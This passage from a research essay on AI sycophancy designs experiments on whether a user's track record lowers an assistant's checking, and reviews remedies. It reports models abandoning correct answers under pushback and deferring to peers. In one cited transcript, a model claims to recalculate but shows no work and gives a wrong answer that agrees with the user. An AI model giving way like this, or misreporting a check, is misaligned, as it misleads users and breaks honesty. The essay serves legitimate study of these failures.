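The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the assistant's answers, because giving the user too much credit can produce almost the same answer as having too little confidence in itself. Suppose the assistant would give the lunch rule a probability of 1% in a new chat. If it gives the designer's three catches full weight on tax law, her endorsement raises that to 11%. Suppose instead that it gives her no more credit than a stranger, but its three mistakes lower its confidence in its own knowledge, so that it starts from 5%. Her endorsement then triples the odds, which raises the probability to 14%.

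The spreadsheet errors justify neither adjustment. The designer noticed a row that the assistant had overlooked, which is little evidence of how much either of them knows about tax law. If a bookkeeper had built the spreadsheet and the designer had found the same three errors, the designer's record would be just as good, but the assistant would have no mistakes of its own to make it doubt itself.

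## How to test for the effect

An experiment on the designer's case should keep her message about lunches word for word and change only the turns before it. Any difference in the assistant's response must then come from those earlier turns. It is harder to tell which feature of them caused the difference, because a conversation in which the user has been right is usually also longer, contains a list of the assistant's mistakes, and has settled into a routine in which the assistant does as the user asks.

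### The conversations to compare

Each conversation opens with an expense spreadsheet that contains four mistakes. In most versions, the user then questions four entries, one per turn. After each turn, an automatic audit compares the sheet with the receipts and the tax guide, shows whether she was right, and reports one of the four mistakes. The assistant's earlier replies are scripted and record each result in the same neutral words, so the model can't copy a pattern of saying "you're right". The record has four turns, one more than the designer's, so that a mixed record can be exactly half right.

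| Earlier turns | What the user does | Odds that her next claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| User right | Finds all four mistakes | 5 to 1 |
| Mixed | Finds two mistakes and questions two correct entries | 1 to 1 |
| User wrong | Questions four correct entries | 1 to 5 |
| Neutral text, same length | Asks for wider columns, new colours and so on | 1 to 1 |
| No history | Sends only the spreadsheet and the target claim | 1 to 1 |

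The odds come from the uniform prior used for earlier records, which gives an expected accuracy of 5/6 after four successes out of four. The best estimate of the record's effect is the difference between the user-right and mixed conditions, because the mixed condition provides a neutral history of equal length, which BenchForm's quizzes lacked. Comparing neutral text with no history shows how much comes from length and routine alone.

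Four other features should vary independently of the record:

- **Who made the mistakes.** In half the conversations the assistant built the spreadsheet, and in the other half a bookkeeper did. This separates the user's successes from the assistant's failures.
- **The subject of the record.** The four entries concern either receipts and dates or tax rules. The target claim is about tax in both cases.
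- **The support for the target claim.** The user either just states her rule or adds a page from a tax adviser's website that agrees with her.
- **Whether the target claim is true.** In the true version, the spreadsheet counts lunches in full, and she writes that they are only half deductible and asks for 50% in the formula.

The three kinds of record, two builders and two subjects make 12 histories. Neutral text with each builder adds two, and the empty history makes 15. Testing each history with two levels of support and two truth values gives 60 conditions. Someone with a small budget could start with eight conditions: the user-right, mixed, neutral and empty histories, each followed by a true or a false claim without support.

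Accepting either version of the lunch claim means editing the formula. But the false version would save the designer money and the true one would cost her money, so a model has a reason to doubt only the false one. Across the whole set of questions, half the true claims and half the false ones should favour the user. Each conversation should also end after one target claim. Otherwise the model could learn that the user is now wrong half the time, whatever her record.

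### Why half the target claims must be true

Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones when the user has no track record. After the user has been right several times, those rates rise to 97% and 40%. The model may be accepting more false claims only because it has become more willing to accept any claim, not because it has become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

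Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates the two. It assumes that each claim gives the model a noisy impression of how likely the claim is to be true, and that the model accepts when the impression is above some threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to whether AI agents should act, and the same formulas work for accepting claims:

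d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims the model accepts, and F is the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions of true and false claims, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold for accepting a claim, relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A lower c means the model accepts claims more readily.

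Without a record, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.84), or −0.22.

| Invented case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Record makes the model readier to accept | 97% | 40% | 2.13 | −0.81 |
| Record also makes it worse at telling true from false | 97% | 80% | 1.04 | −1.36 |
| Record only makes it worse at telling true from false | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.22 |

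In the second row, d′ has hardly changed, so only the model's readiness to accept claims has changed. In the third row, d′ has fallen by half, as it would if the model had stopped checking. The fourth row shows why an experiment needs true claims as well as false ones. Acceptance of false claims rises to 38%, almost the same as in the second row, but for an entirely different reason. The two rows differ clearly only in acceptance of true claims, which is 97% in the second and 77% in the fourth.

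Accuracy alone can hide a difference like this too. Dong and colleagues compared two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of when to call a tool. The models had nearly the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

A good record is a reason to accept more claims, so a model that does so isn't necessarily making a mistake. In this theory, when the odds that a claim is true rise by some factor, a model that adjusts its threshold correctly lowers c × d′ by the natural logarithm of that factor. Between the first two rows, c × d′ falls by 1.27, which would be correct if the odds had risen by a factor of about 3.6. Four successes on the same subject justify a factor of 5, so a perfect reasoner with the same sensitivity would accept even more, about 98% of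 true claims and 47% of false ones. If the record is about receipts and there is an even chance that the skill carries over to tax law, the justified factor is only 2. A perfect reasoner would then accept about 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so a model that accepts 40% of false claims accepts too many.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made this kind of comparison with six families of open models that judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts came from AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of answering "AI" by 2.77. Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. After it, the increase was 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount in five of the six families. The models were given information about the texts, not about a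 speaker, but the results show that a model can adjust in the right direction by far too little or far too much.

In Laubrock's results, d′ should also have stayed constant when only the stated share changed, but it moved by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A change of that size after a user's run of successes would therefore be weak evidence that the model had checked less. In a third of his comparisons, the criterion couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the target claims need to be hard enough that the model accepts some and rejects others.

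### How many questions it takes

Suppose a record raises the acceptance of false claims from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions in each condition, an experimenter needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

questions per condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

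The test needs fewer questions if both conditions use the same ones, because pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, explains that only questions with different outcomes in the two conditions show which condition is better. If D is the share of such questions, the test needs roughly 7.85 × D / 0.1² questions. Suppose the record makes the model switch from rejecting to accepting on 15% of all the false claims, and from accepting to rejecting on 5%. Then D is 20% and about 157 questions are enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing cut the number required by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models, which would reduce 290 to about 135.

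Showing that a record's effect is 10 points larger when the subject stays the same than when it changes takes roughly twice as many questions per condition as detecting a 10-point effect between two conditions, because the estimate combines the noise of four conditions instead of two. Changes in sensitivity (d′) are also hard to measure precisely. With 290 true and 290 false claims in each of two conditions, the margin of error on the change is about 0.4, which is small enough to detect a fall from 2.1 to 1.0 but not one from 2.1 to 1.9.

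It also helps to run each question several times, though repeated runs don't count as separate questions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) took 20 samples per question because a model that gives way a fifth of the time is still most likely to keep its answer, so recording only its most likely response would show no sycophancy. Temperature, the randomness setting, must stay the same throughout. In tests of three models, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and criterion.

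If the record appears to make no difference, the sample may have been too small to detect one. Gupta and colleagues address this by deciding in advance the largest effect they would treat as negligible, then testing whether the measured effect is reliably within that limit.

### What a flip rate hides

Most research on sycophancy reports a flip rate, which counts all abandoned answers alike. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) broke this measure into components with a method they call SycoLens. They replayed a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback from a user, then asked the model to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the user's line. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven frontier models.

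The control matters because models also change their answers without pushback. On some of the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user had said nothing. An ordinary flip rate would have included those changes as if the user had caused them.

The rate at which a model changes its answers under pushback doesn't show whether it rechecked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers on the same arithmetic problems, but Sonnet usually recalculated, while Haiku mostly gave way without any working. The share of Sonnet's replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. When a fairly confident user stated the opposite answer, Haiku abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by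 about 16 percentage points.

The average also depends on how sure the model was. On moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's answers were nearly evenly split than when they all agreed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly found that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong. An experimenter should therefore ask each target question many times beforehand, each time in a new chat, and report results separately for firm and uncertain answers. The lunch rule could belong in either group, depending on the model.

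Stating an answer and disagreeing with the model's answer are also different interventions. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, the models' ranking by how much they gave way to a stated opinion was practically unrelated to their ranking by how much they gave way to a bare challenge. GPT-5-mini moved 38 points under an opinion and 5 under a mild challenge, while Haiku 4.5 moved 13 under an opinion and 22 under a mild challenge.

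Tran separated the two on 200 factual questions by sending Qwen2.5-7B different follow-up messages after the same first answer.

| The user's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States the correct answer and says the model is wrong | 65 | 15 |
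| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| States a wrong answer and says the model is wrong | 0 | 30 |

Adding disagreement to a correct answer made little difference, and adding it to a wrong answer made the model less likely to give way. The designer's message is a plain statement, because she states a rule without accusing the assistant of anything. If one condition used "lunches are fully deductible" and another used "that 50% looks wrong", the experiment would measure the effect of the wording as well as the effect of the record.

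This has already happened in SycEval, a published benchmark, which reported that objections raised before a model answers cause more sycophancy than those raised afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, among SycEval's weaker objections, only the early ones named an answer. Naming an answer raised agreement by 14 to 50 points. When both early and late objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five cases they tested.

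The instruction about how to format the reply can affect the result. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to a user's objection 80.1% of the time when the objection ended by telling it to reply with a single letter, compared with 59.5% without that instruction. A one-letter reply leaves the model no room to work anything out, so an experiment on whether models check claims should let them answer freely.

### Scoring the reply

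The assistant might leave the formula unchanged and answer, "Great point! You may want to confirm how this applies to your situation." It has not accepted the false rule, but the designer could easily think it agrees. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how well people notice such corrections. Its annotation method labels individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation, whereas most studies give the whole reply one label. When users mentioned a false statement while asking seven models for study resources or papers, 65.3% of the replies contained some pushback, but 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with affirmation.

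In a study of 300 people, participants rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading such replies. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered their ratings. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation. Among Chinese speakers, the only type that worked was affirmation (praise or confirmation) followed by indirect pushback. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three contained the pushback, so many readers may have missed it.

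The designer's experiment therefore needs to score both whether the formula changed and whether the reply plainly says that her rule is wrong. Her record might not affect the first score but might make the assistant so polite that she misses the correction. Scoring the edit also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions. Some models in Dong and colleagues' study preferred the word "No", and Huang and Zhang found that pushback itself can strengthen that preference.

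A test should not count friendliness as agreement. If the assistant thanks the designer for her earlier catches and then explains the 50% limit, it has done nothing wrong. *FIGS* deals with this by scoring ten-turn conversations on two separate scales, one for unwarranted agreement and one for whether the model acknowledges what the user said about her feelings and circumstances. Of eight models, Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate on agreement (26.2%) and the highest on acknowledgment (26.4%). Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the time on agreement and 5.5% on acknowledgment. A benchmark that measured only agreement would have missed Grok's weakness on acknowledgment.

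In *FIGS*, the judging model scores agreement by finding the sentence that most favours the user's position and assessing how the reply would change without it. The failure is minor if the recommendation would stay the same and serious if the reader would come away with a different message. The judge agreed with human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other. One of its rules penalises a model that fails to change its position when the user supplies good evidence, but no model broke that rule in any of 16 test runs. *FIGS* can therefore show that a model gives way too easily, but it has not yet detected one that resists good evidence. Using true target claims fills that gap, as does labelling every claim for validity and stakes before judging the reply, which is how the SycoDrift test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) works.

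### Counting the checks

A fall in d′ suggests that the model checked less, but d′ can stay constant while checking declines. Suppose the target claims concern the expense policy of a fictional client, which the model can learn only by opening a file. When it opens the file, it always decides correctly. When it doesn't, it accepts true and false claims at the same rate. Then the share of true claims it accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts equals the share of conversations in which it opened the file.

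Without a record of the user being right, the model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a difference of 70 points. For the model that accepts 97% and 40%, the difference is 57 points. By this measure, checking has fallen by 13 points, although d′ is still 2.1. The formula for d′ assumes that the model has a graded impression of every claim, which doesn't hold if a lookup settles whether the claim is true. Only a log of what the model did can show which description is right.

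An invented policy makes checking easy to log. The experimenter counts only the times the model opens the relevant page before it edits the formula, then compares that count with the same model's no-history baseline. Chen made the same comparison with purchased checks. For claims that a model can verify by calculation, the experimenter counts how often it redoes the calculation. Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recalculating only if it contained at least three intermediate values.

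A model can open a policy file without using its contents, so the test should measure more than how often the model opens it. The life-support students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis would have passed a test that counted clicks. To catch this, the experimenter can replace the file with one that has the opposite rule and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the model's decision changes with the file, the lookup affected the decision. If the user's record makes the decision follow the file less closely, the model is checking less effectively, even if it opens the file just as often.

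Reading the model's written reasoning instead is less reliable. Some developers hide it, so an experimenter can't compare all models. Where it is visible, its style varies too much for word counts to measure checking reliably. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the word "wait", which often marks a second look, appeared in more than 95% of the reasoning texts from Qwen 3.5 models and in 2.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can also check a simple fact without writing anything about it. Asking for written reasoning also changes the behaviour being tested. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that it reduced sycophancy, especially when the model's original answer was correct. Every condition should therefore use the same reasoning setting.

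A model can also mention a check without showing it. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and reached a value on the correct side of a threshold. The user then stated the opposite answer fairly confidently. Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value that agreed with the user. A search for the word "recalculate" would have counted that reply as a check.

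## Ways to restore checking and what they cost

Developers could stop an assistant from giving the designer's record too much weight by telling it to doubt her, by changing the model, or by showing it her claim without the record. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but never with a user's record.

| Remedy | What it changes | Record in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts against sycophancy, activation steering | Instructions or internal activations | None |
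| Removing weights | The model | An outside source's stated record, in some prompts |
| Judging the claim in a fresh context | What the model reads | A peer's or teammate's shown record, as a baseline only |
| Turning claims into questions | The user's wording | None |
| Estimating reliability first | The order in which the model reads things | Peers' shown record |
| Personas and reflection | Instructions | Peers' shown record |
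| Reinforcement learning among peers | The model | Peers' record of agreeing with the model |
| Consistency training | The model | None |

### Less deference, fewer corrections accepted

A remedy can reduce sycophancy by making a model better at weighing claims or just by making it less likely to change its answers. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave in to users much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also accepted far fewer good corrections. That might only mean that Opus 5 was more confident in its answers, so the researchers also compared each model's behavior before and after a remedy.

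Researchers wrote two system prompts, which are instructions given before the conversation. A "reflective" prompt told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. An "assertive" one told it to treat users' claims as hypotheses and not to give way to mere pushback. They also tried activation steering on two small open models, adding a fixed direction to the models' internal activations. The prompts mention only the user, yet they also made models adopt fewer answers from experts, textbooks and tools. The drops in adoption for users and for trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 across the open ones. These figures are rough because they come from so few models and remedies.

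Liu and colleagues wrote a similar prompt, which tells the model to be sceptical of information from the user and to rely on its own knowledge. An assistant that followed it would resist the lunch rule, but it would also doubt the designer when she says that the smudged receipt reads $48, because it has no knowledge of its own about that receipt. If a remedy halved every log-odds shift, the lunch rule, which the assistant considers 1% likely, would rise to 3% instead of 11%, and the assistant should reject it in either case. The $48 reading would rise from 25% to 54% instead of 80%. The remedy would therefore do nothing useful for the lunch rule, which the assistant already knows to be false, and would do real harm to its judgment of the receipt, which depends on the designer's word.

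Some remedies also damaged abilities unrelated to users' claims. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with flip rates in the first two columns of figures. The trivia questions contained no claims. The last row is for weight pruning, which removes part of the model.

| Remedy | Flip rate, user gives no argument | Flip rate, user gives an argument | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
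| None | 57.4% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| Reflective prompt | 21.8% | 79.2% | 37.2% |
| Assertive prompt | 43.2% | 89.5% | 53.6% |
| Activation steering | 55.0% | 85.3% | 21.6% |
| Weight pruning | 37.5% | 55.4% | 61.6% |

The reflective prompt worked best against claims made without a reason, but it lowered the model's trivia score by 25 points. Steering lowered the score by 41 points and hardly reduced sycophancy. Neither the reflective nor the assertive prompt helped much once the user gave a reason. On Qwen2.5-7B, the assertive prompt worked better than the reflective one, but it reduced the flip rate only from 51.3% to 43.6% and roughly halved the trivia score. Larger models may lose less accuracy when following such instructions.

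### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Prompts affect everything a model does, so their side effects don't show that sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by removing a tiny number of weights from the two small models.

1. They collected 512 exchanges in which the model had given way to a user who offered no good evidence, and 512 ordinary ones, made up of factual questions and general instructions.
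2. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, a number that is higher when a given reply is less likely. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w. A large positive value on the first set means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic replies less likely.
3. They protected the weights that mattered most to the ordinary replies. Among the rest, they set to zero the 1,000 that ranked highest on the sycophantic ones, out of billions.

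Neither set contained a claim from an outside source. If these weights only made the model please users, removing them should not have changed how it responds to an expert or a textbook. The next table gives Llama's average log-odds shift towards the claimed answer, before and after the pruning. Some of the reliable sources were described as right 90% of the time, so this is one of the few remedies tested against a stated record, though the record was not a user's.

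| Claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, after the model's mistake | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| Wrong, after a correct answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |

Llama's response to correct claims fell by about half, while its response to wrong claims fell by 35% to 40%. In Qwen, the response to wrong claims fell more than the response to correct ones.

Some of the updating that Llama lost to pruning was excessive. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of 3.3, and Llama had been shifting nearly twice that far for reliable sources. After the pruning, its shifts were about the right size, though the comparison is rough because the average includes experts and textbooks with no stated accuracy. The more worrying change is that the pruned model barely distinguished the user from a reliable source. A stranger's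 unsupported claim justifies a shift of only 1.1, but the model still shifted about three times that far for the user. The difference between the two columns fell from 0.90 to 0.25 on wrong claims and disappeared on correct ones. Qwen kept most of its difference.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user. In Llama, 39% of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before, and in Qwen, 30% were. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore use some of the same weights but not all of them. A remedy might be able to target one without the other, but nobody has found one yet.

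The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt. A user's track record might affect checking because the model copies a run of "you're right", and removing these weights might not prevent that copying.

### Showing the model the claim without the record

An assistant can also assess the claim in a new context, without the earlier conversation, and use the answer it gets there. Experiments with a no-history baseline indicate what this would do. In the quizzes of Weng and colleagues, removing the history would have helped Llama3-70B, which gave up about three times as many correct answers when it saw the peers' good record, but harmed Gemma2-27B, which gave up fewer when it saw the record. In Chen's password game, starting fresh every time would have cost Claude Opus 4.6's players about 3.5 coins a game in extra checks, and with a teammate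 that was always right, there would have been no errors to prevent.

A fresh context can also remove facts that could change the answer. If the designer mentioned twenty messages ago that a client reimburses her lunches and keeps the receipts, the new context needs to include that, but it should leave out her opinion of the rule and the assistant's earlier praise.

The assistant could instead keep the history and write down its own answer before it reads the user's. In a chat, the question and the user's view usually arrive together, so the software would have to split the message. The drawback is that the assistant can become stubborn. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that a model that saw its own reasoning as its previous turn resisted bad advice but also rejected most good corrections.

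In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) changed the user's wording rather than the model. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions: plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), in the first or third person, for and against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and assertions. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher, and more so when the user sounded more certain.

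They then tested this as a remedy. In the one-step version, the model restates the user's assertion as a question and answers that. In the two-step version, one model writes the question and passes only the question to another. A third prompt told the model not to be sycophantic. In their statistical model, the two-step version cut the odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy by a factor of about 5.4, the one-step version by about 2.6 and the plain instruction by about 1.9 (drops of 1.68, 0.97 and 0.62 in log-odds). Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" did less than the plain instruction.

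Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion and so gives a reply little to flatter or agree with. The topics had no correct answers, the scores were low to begin with (the median was 1), and Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether replies stayed factually accurate. Each conversation also had only one turn, so no user had a record. The two versions would differ more in a longer conversation, where the one-step version would leave the designer's three catches visible to the model that answers and the two-step version would hide them.

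The rewritten question has to be a real one. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that adding a tag to an assertion pushes the listener towards confirming it, so "Lunches are fully deductible, right?" is hardly better than the designer's original. The study also criticizes most measures of sycophancy for treating zero as the best score, which means that a remedy that made a model contradict users for no reason would look like a complete success.

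### Estimating reliability before seeing the question

A fresh context discards the record, but Epistemic Context Learning, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses it. In the first stage, the model reads only the history and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. In the second stage, it sees this profile in place of the history, along with the new question and the peers' answers. The model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, so a persuasive answer can't affect its view of who is reliable.

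Separating the two stages matters in training too. In a test with two peers, Zhou and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, for naming the reliable one. Its accuracy on coding questions was 89.2% with two-stage training, compared with 75.7% with ordinary training on the whole context. When they added the same reward to the ordinary training, accuracy fell to 55.4%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

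Larger models improved with the two-stage method without training. In one test, one of four peers was always right and the other three were always wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% when it saw the four answers and no history, and 97.8% with the two-stage method. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 83.3% to 87.8%, and GPT-5-mini from 84.4% to 87.8%. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were four ordinary models of different strengths. With those peers, Gemini scored lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the method (85.0%) than without a history (92.5%), a difference of three questions out of 40.

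The method is meant to increase reliance on a good record, so it also does more harm when a peer with a good record is wrong. On GPQA with one truthful peer, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.5% to 97.5%, a gain of 10 points. When that peer turned wrong and another was right, accuracy was 35.0%, a loss of 52.5 points. At those rates, the method raises accuracy on average only if the trusted peer is wrong less than 16% of the time. Under the uniform prior, a peer with five successes out of five has a 14% chance of being wrong next, so even a perfect record of that length barely justifies the method on these questions. On MMLU-Pro, where the loss was smaller, the method would raise average accuracy up to an error rate of 43%.

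Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by also giving the second stage the model's own independent reasoning about the question. They tested this on GPQA with all the peers wrong in the last round. The table shows accuracy when the model had named its most reliable peer and saw only the peers' answers.

| Model | No history | Two stages | Two stages and its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
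| GPT-5-mini | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

The addition raised accuracy against unanimous wrong peers in eleven of the twelve versions tested, by about 10 points on average. Accuracy also rose by about 3 points when the reliable peer was right. This is the best sign so far that a remedy can restore some independence without making a model reject good information. The recovery is far from complete, since Gemini answered 90% of these questions correctly when it worked alone. Each test had only 40 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

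A profile that described the designer only as "reliable" would be worse than no profile. A useful one would need to record what she was right about and how the assistant found out. In her case, that means three spreadsheet entries, each confirmed in the cells, and no claims about tax. Even an accurate profile might not be enough, because giving models the exact probabilities in Chu and Huang's scenarios corrected some decisions but made others worse.

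### Personas, reflection and training

Weng and colleagues tested prompts on models that were shown their peers' records. One of the two kinds replaced "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent, critical thinker. They measured the share of a model's correct answers that stayed correct both when reliable peers gave wrong answers and when unreliable peers gave right ones. With the new description, Llama3-70B's share rose from 28.6% to 40.0%, and Qwen2-72B's rose from 57.6% to 68.6%. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from peers who were right but had no record. Shapira and colleagues found the same drawback with users.

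The second prompt asked the model to double-check its answer. This cut Llama3-70B's flip rate after five correct rounds from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. When Qwen reconsidered, it tended to drop its own answer and join the majority. The prompt didn't specify where to look for errors, and the six peers' answers were still in the context. An assistant that reconsiders the lunch rule with the designer's three catches in its context could also drop its own answer and agree with the designer.

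Song and colleagues compared prompts with training in their KAIROS quizzes, where peers have a record of agreeing with the model. Among these peers, models answered an average of 52.4% of questions correctly when prompted with an independent persona and 48.2% when asked to reflect. After supervised fine-tuning to reproduce correct answers, they averaged 44.2%. The fine-tuning seems to have taught them to follow the group, since they corrected more of their mistakes (up 6.6 points) but kept far fewer of their correct answers (down 16.3 points).

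Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, did better. The best version let models reason freely and averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% among peers. Making models debate with themselves as well brought no improvement. Song and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning often widened the gap between a model's score alone and its score among peers. That concern is reasonable, but a model that scores 60.7% among peers is still more useful than one that scores 50% everywhere. Training reduced deference only modestly. When peers who had always agreed with Qwen2.5-14B gave a plausible wrong answer, the model kept 57.7% of its correct answers after reinforcement learning, compared with 54.0% before.

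Consistency training seems like a natural way to remove the influence of a user's opinion. Africa and Mani tested seven forms of it, two of which target that influence directly. In the first, the experimenter records the model's answer to a plain question, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is, and then trains the model to give the same answer when a user adds that she thinks it is 14. The second does the same with the model's internal activations instead of its words.

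All seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, although several of the methods usually reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring. Africa and Mani partly explain this with a proof about methods that generate several replies and train on the highest-scoring one. If higher-scoring replies are more likely to be sycophantic, this selection increases sycophancy, and generating more replies increases it further. For example, if half of a model's replies are sycophantic and these always score higher, the highest-scoring of three will be sycophantic 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The test was hard because the models had first learned to confirm whatever users proposed. It also included no users with a track record.

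Even if this training worked, a model that learned to answer identically with and without the user's claim would ignore her when she is right. If the training pairs differed in her track record instead, the model would learn to ignore the record, which is sensible for a question about tax law but wrong for one about a smudged receipt. Of two other changes to training, inoculation prompting slightly reduced accuracy, and using examples of corrected users worked only on the subject of those examples.

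### A procedure for the spreadsheet

Since no remedy makes a model weigh every claim correctly, a practical system can sort claims by whether the assistant can check them. The procedure below keeps the designer's record only when the assistant can't check her claim. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Separate the claim from the instruction.** The designer's message contains a claim about tax and a request to edit. The software holds the edit until it has dealt with the claim.
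2. **Decide whether a check is possible and worth its cost.** A fixed rule should make this decision, because an assistant that has just seen her succeed three times may decide that no check is necessary. The rule could require a lookup before any change to a formula that rests on tax law, since the lookup is cheap and a mistake could be expensive.
3. **Check the claim in a fresh context.** The new context contains a neutral question: "What share of the cost of business lunches can a self-employed designer deduct on a 2025 US federal return?" It includes the relevant facts she has given and the current guide. It leaves out her answer, her record and the existing 50%. The model must quote the passage it relies on, which makes it harder to open the guide and ignore it.
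4. **Act on the result.** The guide gives a limit of 50%. The assistant leaves the formula alone, tells her plainly that the rule is wrong, and asks whether a client reimburses her lunches and receives the records. If she says yes, it goes back to step 3 with the new facts.
5. **Use the record when no check is available.** The smudged receipt is such a case. Her three catches concerned the same kind of entry, so the assistant enters $48 and adds a note that the figure comes from her.
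6. **Keep the record by subject.** The assistant now notes three successes out of three on entries and none out of one on tax rules. It leaves the receipt out, because nothing has confirmed it.

Some claims fall between the two cases. Suppose the guide is unavailable, and in a fresh context the model gives the lunch rule a probability of 10%. Her record then counts, but for less because the subject has changed. If there is an even chance that her skill with entries carries over to tax law, her expected accuracy is 65% and the multiplier is about 5.6, which raises the rule's probability to 38%. That is high enough to make the question worth another look but too low to justify changing the formula, so the assistant should ask where she read the rule.

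The procedure requires an extra model call for each claim it checks, and it is only as reliable as the facts and documents in the fresh context. An old copy of the guide from the years of the 100% deduction would confirm her mistake. The log from step 6 limits a different risk, that one success on tax or one failure affects how the model treats everything she says. After one wrong claim about tax, her expected accuracy on that subject is 1/3 and her next unsupported tax rule gets a multiplier of 1.5, half what a stranger's would get, but her next correction to a date or a total still gets 12.
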